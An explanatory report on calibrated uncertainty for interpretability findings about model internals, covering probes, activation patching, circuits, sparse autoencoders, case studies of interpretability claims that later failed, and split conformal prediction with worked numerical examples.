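# Calibrated uncertainty for interpretability findings about the internals of AI models

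## What a finding about a model's internals is, and what an error bar on it means

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and how they turn an input into an output. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic. Its numerical settings, called weights, come from training on data rather than a programmer's design, so reading the code explains very little about how a language model produces its next word. Researchers therefore record the numbers a network computes as it runs, or change those numbers and see how the output changes. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch that tries to describe the internal mechanism. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys it with a focus on AI safety, where people hope to detect deception or hidden dangerous behaviour that tests of the output alone would miss.

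Researchers in this field usually summarise a finding as one number, such as the accuracy with which a classifier recovers a concept from a layer, or the share of a behaviour that returns when one component is restored. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) points out that error bars are rare, at least for claims about circuits (defined below). How far to believe such a number is partly a statistical question.

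### What researchers measure

A language model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and then rewrites that vector layer by layer. An *activation* is the vector at one layer and one token position, as *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) explains it to non-experts. Researchers also use the word for the output of a single component within a layer. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", the activation at layer 20 for the token "Tower" is one such list of unlabeled numbers.

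A *probe* is a small classifier or regression that a researcher trains to predict some property from activations. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews the technique, which became one of the standard ways to analyse language models. Many probes are linear, which means they compute a weighted sum $w^\top h + b$ from an activation $h$. Suppose a researcher runs 800 film reviews through a language model and saves the activation at the last token of layer 8 for each one. The researcher then trains a linear probe on half of the reviews to separate favourable from unfavourable ones, where a sum above zero means "favourable", and tests it on the other half. It gets 348 of the 400 test reviews right, which is 87%. The rest of this section uses this invented probe as its example.

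An *attribution score* is a number representing how much one part of the input, or one internal component, contributed to an output. For the review "thin plot, superb acting", a method might give "superb" a score of +0.6 and "thin" a score of −0.3. Many methods use the gradient, the rate at which the output changes when some internal number changes slightly. Edge attribution patching, for example, multiplies the gradient by the difference between a component's activations on two inputs. According to Barez and colleagues, it can score every connection in a network from two forward runs and one backward run. This is fast, but the product is only a straight-line approximation of how the output would change if the activations were actually swapped.

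*Activation patching* actually performs the swap. In an example from Lincroft and colleagues, the model completes a prompt about the Eiffel Tower with "Paris" and one about the Colosseum with "Rome". The researcher reruns the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and position with the one from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carried enough information to change it.

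A *recovery score* puts a number on the move. Let $g$ be the model's raw score (its *logit*) for "Paris" minus its raw score for "Rome". Call the Eiffel Tower run clean and the Colosseum run corrupted. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes the recovery as

$$\Delta = \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{g_{\text{patch}} - g_{\text{corr}}}{g_{\text{clean}} - g_{\text{corr}}}\right).$$

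If $g$ is 4 on the clean run, −4 on the corrupted run and 2 after the patch, the recovery is 6/8, or 0.75. Clipping sets recoveries above 1 to 1 and recoveries below 0 to 0.

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that is claimed to carry out a particular behaviour. The standard example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model. The model has 12 layers with 12 *attention heads* each, which are components that move information from earlier tokens to later ones. The task was *indirect object identification*, in which the model has to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right word is "Mary", and a simple rule for finding it is to list the names so far, drop the one that occurs twice, and output the one that is left.

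Wang and colleagues found 26 heads that seem to carry out roughly this rule. Some detect that "John" has appeared before. Others use that signal to stop later heads from attending to "John", and the last group, called name-mover heads, copies the remaining name to the output. To check the circuit, they replaced the output of every head outside it with that head's average output over similar sentences with three unrelated names. This removes the information about who is who but preserves the grammar. On average, the full model scored "Mary" 3.56 logits above "John". With only the circuit's heads working normally, the gap fell by 0.46, or 13%. Researchers call this kind of match between an explanation and the full model *faithfulness*.

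*SAE features* are an attempt to find better units than heads or single neurons, since one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network, which researchers train to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

$$h \approx z_1 d_1 + z_2 d_2 + \dots, \quad \text{with nearly every } z_i \text{ equal to zero.}$$

Each direction $d_i$ is a feature, and a researcher names it by looking at the texts on which its $z_i$ is large. For example, a feature might be named for becoming active on words that start with S, but such names can mislead. Barez and colleagues describe how a "starts with S" feature can stay at zero on "short" because a narrower feature for "short" has absorbed part of the "starts with S" direction.

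### Where the randomness comes from

A trained network produces the same activations and the same output every time it is given the same input and intervention, so these measurements don't involve chance in the way that an opinion poll does. Asiaee starts from this fact in developing a statistical treatment. (Chatbots give varying replies because software draws each token at random from the probabilities that the network computes, but those probabilities are the same each time for the same input.) It is therefore reasonable to ask what an error bar on one of these measurements describes.

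The error bar describes variation that comes from the researcher's side of the experiment. The researcher could have picked reviews other than the 800 used, and other people would have labelled a few of those 800 differently. Contrasting the Eiffel Tower with a landmark other than the Colosseum would have given a different recovery score. For this reason, Méloux and colleagues treat a component's importance as a random variable that depends on the prompt and its contrast, rather than as a fixed property. SAEs start training from random weights, so a different random seed can yield different features. The result also depends on analysis settings, such as the layer, the metric, or the threshold above which a connection counts as part of the circuit.

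These sources of variation differ in whether they are randomly sampled. Wang and colleagues generated their sentences by filling 15 templates with random names, places and objects, so the population is known exactly and anyone can draw more sentences from it. Researchers do not randomly sample the layer they study. A confidence interval requires a description of how the sample was drawn, and for analysis settings that description is usually added afterwards or made up. Interpretability researchers do have one advantage over pollsters, which is that collecting more data takes only computing time unless humans have to supply labels.

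### What an error bar refers to

An *estimand* is the exact quantity that a study tries to measure, including the population of inputs and interventions it refers to. "The accuracy of the sentiment probe" is not yet an estimand. "The share of English film reviews on a given website for which this probe, applied to layer 8, agrees with the reviewer's star rating" is one. In the notation of Asiaee, the general form is

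$$\theta = \mathbb{E}_{(X,I)\sim \mathcal{D}\times\Pi}\,[\,Y(X,I)\,].$$

We draw an input $X$ from a stated distribution $\mathcal{D}$ and an intervention $I$ from a stated distribution $\Pi$, compute a score $Y$ between 0 and 1, and average over all such draws. A plain probe involves no intervention, so $\Pi$ drops out. When there is an intervention, the choice of $\Pi$ matters a great deal. For example, one test swaps internal variables between two runs of a network, each variable with probability $p$. The disturbance is mild at $p = 0.1$ and severe at $p = 0.5$, and a good score on the mild test is no evidence of a good score on the severe one.

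An *estimator* is the recipe that turns finite data into a guess at the estimand. Here it is the share of correct answers, which comes to 348/400, or 0.87. A *confidence interval* is a range computed by a procedure that captures the estimand in a stated share of repeated studies. The standard error of the probe's accuracy is $\sqrt{0.87 \times 0.13/400}$, about 0.017, and two standard errors either way give a 95% interval from roughly 84% to 90%. The 95% is the procedure's success rate, so if a hundred teams each drew their own 400 reviews, about 95 of their intervals would contain the probe's true accuracy. *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics* (Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg, 2024) lists among the classic misreadings the claim that the truth lies between 84% and 90% with probability 95%.

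A *prediction set* concerns a single new case, such as the next review. It might contain only "favourable", or both labels when the probe cannot separate them. *Coverage* is the probability that an interval or set contains the true value, which is the estimand (here, the probe's accuracy) for a confidence interval and the new review's label for a prediction set. The confidence interval shrinks towards a point as the number of test reviews grows, but the prediction set for a sarcastic review may always contain both labels, because more test reviews do not make that review easier for the probe to classify. Conformal prediction, which recurs throughout this report, uses held-out data to build prediction sets with guaranteed average coverage, provided that the data are exchangeable (roughly, that their order carries no information).

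*Calibration* is how closely stated confidence matches how often the statement is right. When a calibrated probe gives reviews a 90% chance of being favourable, about 90% of them are. Calibration alone doesn't make a probe useful. A probe that outputs 50% for every review in an evenly split pile is perfectly calibrated but can't tell favourable reviews from unfavourable ones. The same standard applies to error bars. If a method's "95%" intervals contain the truth only 70% of the time, they are overconfident, whatever formula produced them.

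Bordt and colleagues think explainable machine learning is applied statistics, with high-dimensional functions in place of datasets. A mean reduces a large dataset to one number, and an attribution method reduces a function with thousands of inputs to a short vector. Probes and SAEs fit this description even better because they summarize an actual dataset, the activations. Bordt and colleagues think an algorithm's explanation only superficially resembles a person's account of their own reasons. The rival view is that the explanation should work like such an account and earn trust in the same way.

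We can use this position's central distinction, between a statistic's mathematical form and its interpretation (the question about the world that it answers), without accepting the rest. Different attribution methods give very different scores for the same prediction, so they cannot all be measuring what people mean by "importance". An error bar applies to the statistic, not to the everyday word that somebody later uses for it.

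### Three doubts about a probe at 87%

A reader can doubt the 87% in three ways. Statistical tools deal well with sampling error, partly with sensitivity to method, and hardly at all with identification.

*Sampling error* arises because other reviews from the same pool might give a figure other than 87%. The interval from 84% to 90% accounts for this error, and four times as many test reviews would halve the interval's width. The interval is valid only if the test reviews were drawn independently from the pool and nobody tuned the probe on them. It doesn't apply to restaurant reviews, which are a different population with a different estimand.

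*Sensitivity to method* is the possibility that another layer, seed or metric would not give 87%. Suppose the same procedure gives 81% at layer 6, 84% at layer 7 and 87% at layer 8. Barez and colleagues propose dividing the range of results by their mean, which here gives 6/84, or about 7%. Adding more reviews will not remove that spread. If the researcher tried all the layers on the test reviews and reported the best result, the 87% is probably also too high.

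The choice of metric can matter even more. Wang and colleagues report that GPT-2 small gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one in 99.3% of their sentences, but that the right name's average probability is only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts the model's accuracy on the task at 79.7%. So whether GPT-2 small can do the task depends on how success is measured. Researchers should rerun an analysis over a declared list of settings and publish the spread of results, but that spread covers only the settings they chose to list.

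*Identification* is the concern that even an exact accuracy of 87% does not show that the model uses sentiment for anything. An activation can contain information from earlier processing that no later layer uses. The probe may also be detecting something correlated with sentiment, such as the length of the review. Testing on a million reviews would measure the accuracy to within a tenth of a percentage point, but it would not settle whether the model relies on sentiment or ignores it, because both explanations predict 87%. Statisticians call a question identifiable when unlimited data would single out one answer. Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that the most common questions in interpretability are not identifiable.

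A different kind of experiment helps more than a larger sample. The researcher can delete the probe's direction from the activation,

$$\tilde h = h - \frac{h^\top w}{\|w\|^2}\, w,$$

and check whether the model gets worse at, say, recommending films. If it does, that is evidence that the deleted information mattered, though the deletion may have damaged other concepts too. If nothing changes, the information may still matter, because the network may hold a second copy. Wang and colleagues ran into a version of this with the name-mover heads. They knocked out all of them at once, and to their surprise the logit difference dropped by only 5%, because other heads took over the job. An error bar around that 5% could be as narrow as anyone likes, and a reader who concluded from it that the name-mover heads normally do nothing would still be wrong.

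## Confident claims about model internals that later failed

Wang and colleagues discovered the backup heads in GPT-2 small by knocking out the name mover heads and observing the effect. Several other interpretability findings seemed just as solid until someone ran a similar follow-up experiment. In most of these cases the researchers had measured correctly but concluded too much, which raises the question of whether an error bar would have revealed the problem in each case.

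### One neuron, several meanings

The simplest way to find out what a neuron represents is to run many texts through the model and read the ones that activate the neuron most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) did this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*. BERT is a Google language model from 2018 that can turn a sentence into a vector of 768 numbers, each of which counts as a neuron here. On 164,246 questions from Quora, neuron 221 of the last layer was most active for questions about the meaning of a song, including one by Eric Clapton and one by Johnny Cash. A researcher who looked only at these results would have reported that the neuron represents song meanings.

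The same neuron in the same model had different top sentences when the text came from Wikipedia. These began with a date and reported an event, such as talks about a football stadium or a collision in the Battle of Britain. When the text came from novels, the top sentences described characters taking something out of a briefcase, a pocket or a coat.

Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked whether people were imagining the patterns. Two annotators read each set of ten sentences without knowing whether it was a top-ten list or a random draw. Both saw a pattern in 20 of the 25 lists from neurons but in only 4 of the 29 random draws, so the lists did have something in common. However, both saw a pattern about as often in lists from random directions, which mix all 768 entries in arbitrary proportions (27 of 33). Across the four datasets, each neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns on average.

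Bolukbasi and colleagues favour a geometric explanation. BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the far end of almost any direction holds a cluster of similar sentences. Each of the four datasets also occupies its own region of the space, and a linear classifier could tell them apart with high accuracy. The cluster a researcher finds at the end of a direction therefore depends on the dataset they use.

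Some directions in BERT do keep their meaning across kinds of text. For each neuron, the study sorted sentences into five groups by activation and checked whether the frequency of a given word rose or fell steadily from group to group. In any single dataset, between 23% and 30% of neuron–word pairs passed this test, compared with 1.7% by chance. Only 1.9% passed in all four datasets. That is far more than chance would produce, but fewer than one in ten of the pairs that passed in a single dataset.

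The overlooked uncertainty was whether the label would hold for text from other sources. "Song meanings" was a fair summary of neuron 221 on Quora questions, and testing it on another million Quora questions would have made the label look even better.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Causal tracing is a form of activation patching that Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022 to locate facts inside a language model. In one example, the model completes "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle" at a probability of 0.923. The researcher adds random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle", which cuts the probability to 0.001. The researcher then copies activations from the undisturbed run back in, a few layers at a time. If the probability of "Seattle" rises again, the copied activations carried information about the fact.

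Meng and colleagues found the largest average effects in the early and middle MLP layers. (An MLP, or multilayer perceptron, is the part of each layer that processes every token position separately.) They used this result to build an editing method, ROME, which replaces a fact by making a small change to the weights of one MLP layer in that range. ROME works very well, which seemed to confirm that the facts were stored in those layers.

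In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) checked the connection on 652 individual facts that GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer and how far a ROME edit at the same layer could push the model towards a new, false answer. If tracing shows where to edit, facts with stronger tracing effects at a layer should be easier to edit there. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13. The textbook formula for 652 data points gives a 95% interval of roughly −0.20 to −0.05, so sampling noise does not explain the lack of a positive correlation. At most other layers the correlation was near zero.

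A regression over all the layers they tested supported the same conclusion. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variance in editing success, and adding the tracing effect raised that to 94.8%.

The earlier comparison averaged over facts. On average, tracing effects are large in the early and middle layers, and edits succeed there, but edits also succeed at nearly every other layer. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Tracing placed many individual facts in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20, yet editing methods that work on layers 4 to 9 could still change the model's output for those facts.

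Hase and colleagues looked for the connection again in four other editing tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. Tracing did best on a rather artificial task modelled on tracing itself, in which the edit has to make the model give the right answer to a prompt with noise added. Even there, tracing explained only about 3% more of the variance in editing success.

They do not conclude that causal tracing is invalid. In their reading, tracing shows where activations carry a fact as the model runs, but not where a change to the weights can override it. They also say tracing correctly pointed to the last token of the subject, where ROME works better on average than at other tokens. Their tests covered short English prompts and two fairly small models. Still, the identification doubt applies here, because an edit that works at one layer would probably have worked elsewhere too, so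 its success can no longer count as proof that the fact was stored at that layer.

### A patch that opens an unused route

Tracing copies whole activations, but a concept may take up only one direction within an activation. A natural refinement is to patch that direction and leave the rest alone. If $h_A$ and $h_B$ are the activations on two prompts and $v$ is a vector of length 1, the patched activation is

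$$h_B^{\text{patched}} = h_B + (v^\top h_A - v^\top h_B)\,v.$$

Distributed alignment search (DAS) finds $v$ by repeatedly adjusting it and keeping the changes that make the patch shift the model's output as intended. When one direction out of thousands has a large effect on the answer, the model can seem to represent the concept there.

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, built a tiny network in which this conclusion fails. It takes a number $x$, computes three hidden values $(x, 0, x)$, and outputs twice the second value plus the third. The output is always $x$ and comes entirely from the third value, because the output doesn't depend on the first value and the second, which could affect it, is always zero.

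If we patch from an input of 5 into an input of 1, along a direction that mixes the first two hidden values equally, the patch adds 2 to each of them. This is because the two runs differ by 4 in the first value and not at all in the second, and the direction splits that difference equally. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. Judged by its output, the patch has transferred the input perfectly, but it never changed the third value, which is the only one the network normally uses. Instead, it used a difference in the first value, which doesn't affect the output, to change the second value, which is normally 0.

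Makelov and colleagues found the same effect in GPT-2 small when it completed the sentence about Mary and John. The model passes along a signal about whether the repeated name came first or second, and Wang and colleagues had found no significant contribution from the MLP in layer 8. When Makelov and colleagues patched that entire MLP between sentences with the names in opposite order, the model's preference for the right name grew by 8%, but when they patched only the direction DAS had found inside it, the preference fell by 46.7%.

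It is suspicious for a part to have so much more effect than the whole. This MLP has 3,072 hidden values but passes on only 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation can't influence anything later. Part of the DAS direction lay in those dimensions. If the rest of the direction really carried the signal, removing that part should make little difference, but the effect dropped from 46.7% to 13.5%. For comparison, Makelov and colleagues looked for a direction in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. There the effect was 140.7%, meaning that on average the model scored the wrong name higher than the right one, and the corresponding removal only lowered the effect to 127.5%. As they say, direction-level patching can therefore find a direction that really carries the signal.

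Their result may also explain the puzzle about editing. They show that patching a single direction is approximately equivalent to the kind of weight change ROME makes. An edit can therefore succeed in a layer that doesn't store the fact, by activating a pathway the model normally doesn't use.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) defend DAS, which Geiger helped develop. They argue that the definition of an illusion is so broad that it also rejects intuitive and desirable explanations, and that the illusions found in practice are artifacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The first objection has some support in the original work. Makelov and colleagues note that in the tiny network, rotating the axes turns the illusory direction into the genuine one, so which is "real" depends on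 the choice of coordinates. They answer that in GPT-2 such a rotation would have to mix activations from separate components. Wu and colleagues still think the examples pushed the field forward. However an illusion is defined, a patch that changes the output as intended is not enough to show that the model normally computes its answer that way.

### Damage that any disturbance would cause

Ablation, which means disabling a component to see what breaks, has a related weakness. Researchers often replace the component's output with its average, as Wang and colleagues did, and treat the loss of accuracy as a measure of how much the component's computation mattered. But the replacement also shifts the network's activations, and some parts of a network may be sensitive to any shift of that size.

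Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, separated the two effects in MambaVision, a family of image classifiers that combines attention blocks with Mamba blocks. On 50,000 images, they compared the usual ablation of each block with a control that applied the same change but with its entries shuffled. The shuffled change has exactly the same size and enters at the same place, but is unrelated to what the block computed.

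In the smallest model, removing one block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average. The shuffled push lowered it by almost exactly as much, and the difference, averaged over blocks, was between −0.044 and +0.016 points with 90% confidence. The test can detect a real difference, because in DeiT-Small, an attention-only classifier, removing a block lowered accuracy by up to 4.2 points more than the shuffled push did.

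MambaVision's blocks do contribute, but they compensate for each other, much as the name-mover heads and their backups do. When Kousar and Zia removed all blocks of one type together, the damage was 3.7 to 8.4 times the total from removing each block separately, far more than shuffled pushes produced. Someone who ablated one block at a time, without the shuffled control, could have published a precise damage figure for each block and attributed it to the wrong cause.

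In causal scrubbing, researchers replace an activation with one from a different input that their hypothesis treats as equivalent, rather than with an average. Suppose the hypothesis is that a certain head in GPT-2 only passes on whether the repeated name came first or second. Then the head's output on any other sentence with the names in the same order should work just as well. If the model gets worse after the swap, the head was carrying information that the hypothesis left out. Causal scrubbing therefore tests the whole explanation, including its claim about what doesn't matter, whereas an ordinary ablation only tests whether the component matters.

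### Sparse features and the return to single neurons

The largest reversal, still under way, concerns which units researchers should study. Results like those on BERT helped turn the field away from single neurons. Anthropic's *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023) gave the example of a neuron in a small language model that is active on academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text, and argued for studying SAE features instead.

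SAE features are often easier to name, but SAEs are not the best tool for every purpose. Méloux and colleagues cite two studies from 2025, one of them by Kantamneni and colleagues, as evidence that SAEs often fail to generalise to new settings or tasks. *Decomposing MLP Activations into Interpretable Features* (2025) compared methods on steering, in which a researcher pushes activations along a feature's direction to change what the model writes. A simpler technique, which factorises a table of neuron activations, beat SAEs on Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and GPT-2. It also beat a strong, simple baseline that uses labelled examples to subtract the average activation on texts without a concept from the average on texts with it. An SAE that reconstructs activations accurately and has readable features may still perform worse than such alternatives, and measuring the reconstruction more precisely would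 not reveal this.

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, argued that the move away from neurons had been a mistake. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* treats each neuron's positive and negative activations as two separate "poles". It estimates that in the language model Qwen3-32B roughly 90% of poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, in 2023 a project that Cammarata had started at OpenAI rated about 1.7% of neurons as interpretable by its most generous measure.

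Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools, newer models and a misreading of the old evidence, some of which was Cammarata's own. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. They took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together when they run short of neurons. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the supposed combination back out, and that nobody, as far as Cammarata knows, has published a second example. Many apparent mixtures instead have a traceable history. One neuron first responded to the letters "iy", then to "diy", and eventually to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

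*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), which Anthropic published in November, supports the same conclusion. It examines what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it active. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B is active for both the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John. In both cases it adds "John" to the output, although its inputs alone would suggest that it mixes unrelated concepts. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

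Cammarata's 90% is a share of neuron poles, while the 1% is a share of occasions, so the two numbers measure different things. A neuron that contributed "citation" in one text and "Korean" in another, but never both together, would pass Shone and Dunlap's test and could fail Cammarata's. Neither number directly contradicts the BERT study, because its neurons were entries in the last layer's output vector, whereas the neurons in the 2026 work are hidden units inside the MLPs.

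Goodfire's technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), adds measurements on one model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model that sends each token through a few of its many MLP blocks (the experts). Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero raised the model's loss, its average prediction error, by only 2.9%. A judge model that read a written description of a neuron also predicted with 95% accuracy whether the neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text. This contrast is fairly easy, since random text rarely comes close to the neuron's topic. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons mix unrelated things.

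*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) is the most detailed criticism so far. The group allowed the same 2.9% rise in loss and measured how many neurons 23 open models needed for each token. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, which fits Goodfire's account. But the number of neurons rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000, which is a lot to interpret for one token. Goodfire's figure of 7.8% also left out one expert that is always switched on. Including it raises the share of active neurons kept under the same rule to about 18%. None of this tests the 90% estimate, for which inneratom-ai plan a separate labelling study.

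Descriptions that hold on ordinary text may not hold in unexpected situations. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that one purpose of the field was to anticipate harmful behaviour in such situations. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on practical tasks and found that selected neurons steer a model about as well as trained methods do. As detectors of harmful text, the neurons generally beat keyword search but usually did less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

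### What an error bar would have caught

A wider interval could have warned readers about the BERT neurons, but only if it accounted for variation between datasets. Resampling Quora questions would have produced a narrow interval around the wrong conclusion. Comparing datasets would have shown that neuron 221 had three different meanings in three datasets, making the finding highly uncertain. An interval based on that comparison would still be crude, because there were only four datasets and they weren't chosen at random. The effective remedy was to test the neurons on another population of text. Claims about neurons in 2026 need the same kind of test, with more model families and more unusual texts.

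Sampling error probably affects Cammarata's 90% less than the choice of criterion does. If an audit covered 400 poles, the 95% interval would be about 3 points either way. Cammarata reports a figure closer to 97% after looking only at strong activations and asking whether a neuron's mixture is arbitrary, rather than whether the neuron has one main function. That difference is more than twice the margin of error. Researchers can address this by fixing the criterion before labelling and also publishing the results under several other criteria.

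Causal tracing gave a sound estimate of the average effect at each layer, and a confidence interval around that average would have been narrow and correct, but the average did not bear on editing. Hase and colleagues discovered this without a new population by measuring the correlation between tracing effects and editing success across individual facts.

Error bars could not have revealed the unused route in GPT-2, because both explanations predict the 46.7%. The same problem applies to the ablation damage in MambaVision and to the quality of an SAE that nobody has compared with a simpler method. Each case needed a control, such as patching the whole layer, shuffling the push or running the simpler baseline. With a control, error bars become useful again because the claim is about a difference between two measurements. Kousar and Zia could say that real and shuffled damage differed by less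 than 0.05 points on average only because they had 50,000 images and had computed an interval for the difference.

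## What distribution-free methods guarantee and what they do not

The interval from 84% to 90% for the film-review probe comes from a formula that assumes the probe's accuracy would follow a bell curve over repeated samples. This is approximately true for 400 reviews, but not for small samples or for accuracies near 100%. Distribution-free methods do not need this assumption. They work at any sample size and for any shape of distribution, as long as the researcher collected the data in a suitable way. One family of these methods, conformal prediction, produces a set of possible labels for a new example. The other produces an interval for the average of a quantity with known limits.

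### Exchangeability and independence

Data points are exchangeable if shuffling them would not change their joint distribution, meaning that $(Z_1, \dots, Z_n)$ has the same distribution as $(Z_{\sigma(1)}, \dots, Z_{\sigma(n)})$ for every reordering $\sigma$. A review's position in the list then carries no information about its content.

Data points are independent if knowing some of them gives no information about the others. Independent draws from one population are always exchangeable, but exchangeable data can be dependent. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives the example of drawing without replacement. If a pile holds 50 favourable and 50 unfavourable reviews and the first draw is favourable, the chance that the second is favourable falls from 50/100 to 49/99, so the draws are dependent. They are still exchangeable, because "favourable,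 then unfavourable" is as likely as the reverse. In a more extreme case, a researcher picks one review at random and copies it 400 times. The copies are exchangeable but contain only as much information as one review.

Calibrating a probe on reviews from 2015 and then applying it to reviews from 2026 would break exchangeability, because the language and the films have changed. Campos, Farinhas and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction for Natural Language Processing*, call exchangeability an unrealistic assumption in many language applications, and the next section examines how it fails for activations. Passing data through a network does not in itself break exchangeability. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Calibrated Conformal Abstention for Language Models*, show that if the questions and their correct answers are exchangeable and the model is deterministic, then scores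 computed from the model's responses are exchangeable too. The same reasoning applies to a probe that reads one activation per review, as long as the network and the probe stay fixed.

### Split conformal prediction

Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and others developed conformal prediction from the late 1990s. The version that most people use, split conformal prediction, keeps the data for training separate from the data for calibration. It has four steps:

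1. Choose a score function $s(x, y)$ that is large when label $y$ fits input $x$ badly. If a probe gives each label a probability, a common choice is 1 minus the probability of $y$.
2. Take a calibration set of $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training, and compute each example's score with its correct label.
3. Choose an acceptable error rate $\alpha$ and sort the scores. The threshold $\hat q$ is the $k$-th smallest, where $k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$ and the brackets mean rounding up.
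4. For a new input $x$, output every label whose score is no higher than the threshold: $C(x) = \{y : s(x,y) \le \hat q\}$.

Suppose we calibrate the film-review probe on 99 of the 400 held-out reviews and accept an error rate of 10%. Then $k = 100 \times 0.9 = 90$, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score. If the probe gets 86 of the 99 reviews right, those 86 have scores below 0.5 and the other 13 have scores above it, so the 90th smallest score is above 0.5. If it is 0.62, the prediction set for a new review contains every label that the probe gives a probability of at least 38%. A review that the probe rates 95% likely to be favourable gets the set {favourable}, and one that it rates 55% likely to be favourable gets both labels.

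A better probe can produce empty sets. If it gets 95 of the 99 right, the 90th smallest score is below 0.5, perhaps 0.4. A label then needs a probability of at least 60% to be included, so the review at 55% gets an empty set. An empty set always counts as an error, but the guarantee allows errors on 10% of reviews.

The proof that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ needs only ranks. Take the 99 calibration scores and add the score of a new review with its correct label, which we don't know but which exists. If these 100 scores are exchangeable and no two are equal, the new one is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. The prediction set contains the correct label exactly when the new score is no higher than the 90th smallest calibration score, which happens when it ranks among the lowest 90 of the 100. In general,

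$$P\big(Y_{\text{new}} \in C(X_{\text{new}})\big) = \frac{k}{n+1} = \frac{\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil}{n+1} \ge 1-\alpha.$$

If there are no ties, rounding up adds at most $1/(n+1)$ to average coverage, so the general bounds with 99 calibration reviews are 90% and 91%. Because $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$ is a whole number in this case, nothing is rounded and average coverage is exactly 90%.

The "+1" accounts for the new example. With 100 calibration reviews, the 90th smallest score would give coverage of only 90/101, or 89.1%, so the threshold is the 91st. With eight reviews, the threshold would be the 9th smallest of eight scores, which doesn't exist, so the method sets the threshold to infinity and every prediction set contains both labels.

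Ties can push coverage well above the target. Suppose the score is 0 for the label the probe predicts and 1 for the other label. With 86 zeros and 13 ones, the 90th smallest score is 1, so every set contains both labels. Coverage is then 100%, but the sets give no information about which label is correct.

The coverage guarantee holds even if the probe's scores are random noise, as Angelopoulos and Bates (2021) point out in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*. A probe that output random probabilities between 0 and 1 would reach 90% coverage by giving both labels to about 80% of reviews. Coverage of 90% is therefore no evidence that a layer encodes sentiment. The size of the prediction sets is more informative, because small sets with the right coverage are possible only if the activations separate the labels.

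The calibration set must also play no part in choosing the probe. In an exercise from Angelopoulos and colleagues, the guarantee no longer holds because someone compares two trained models on the calibration data and keeps the one with the lower error. A researcher who uses the calibration set to pick the best of twelve layers has the same problem, and should choose the layer using reviews outside that set.

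Vellore and Jha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Transformers*, apply conformal prediction to activations in BERT and RoBERTa. Their score for each candidate label compares the activation's distances to its nearest neighbours that have that label and to its nearest neighbours that have other labels. They report that early and intermediate layers often work better than the last one. The guarantee covers the task label, such as the answer to a yes-or-no question. The layer is a setting they tune, and the method would guarantee the same coverage, with larger prediction sets, for a layer that the model ignores.

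### What one calibration set gives

The 90% coverage is an average over calibration sets as well as new reviews. A researcher usually has only one calibration set. If its 99 reviews happen to be easy, the threshold will be too low and the prediction sets will miss more than 10% of labels on new reviews.

Ranks also determine how large this effect is. We can replace each score by the share of the population with a lower score, which turns the scores into uniform random numbers between 0 and 1. The coverage that one calibration set produces is then the 90th smallest of 99 such numbers, and this follows a Beta(90, 10) distribution. Its mean is 0.9 and its standard deviation is

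$$\sqrt{\frac{\alpha(1-\alpha)}{n+2}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.09}{101}} \approx 0.03.$$

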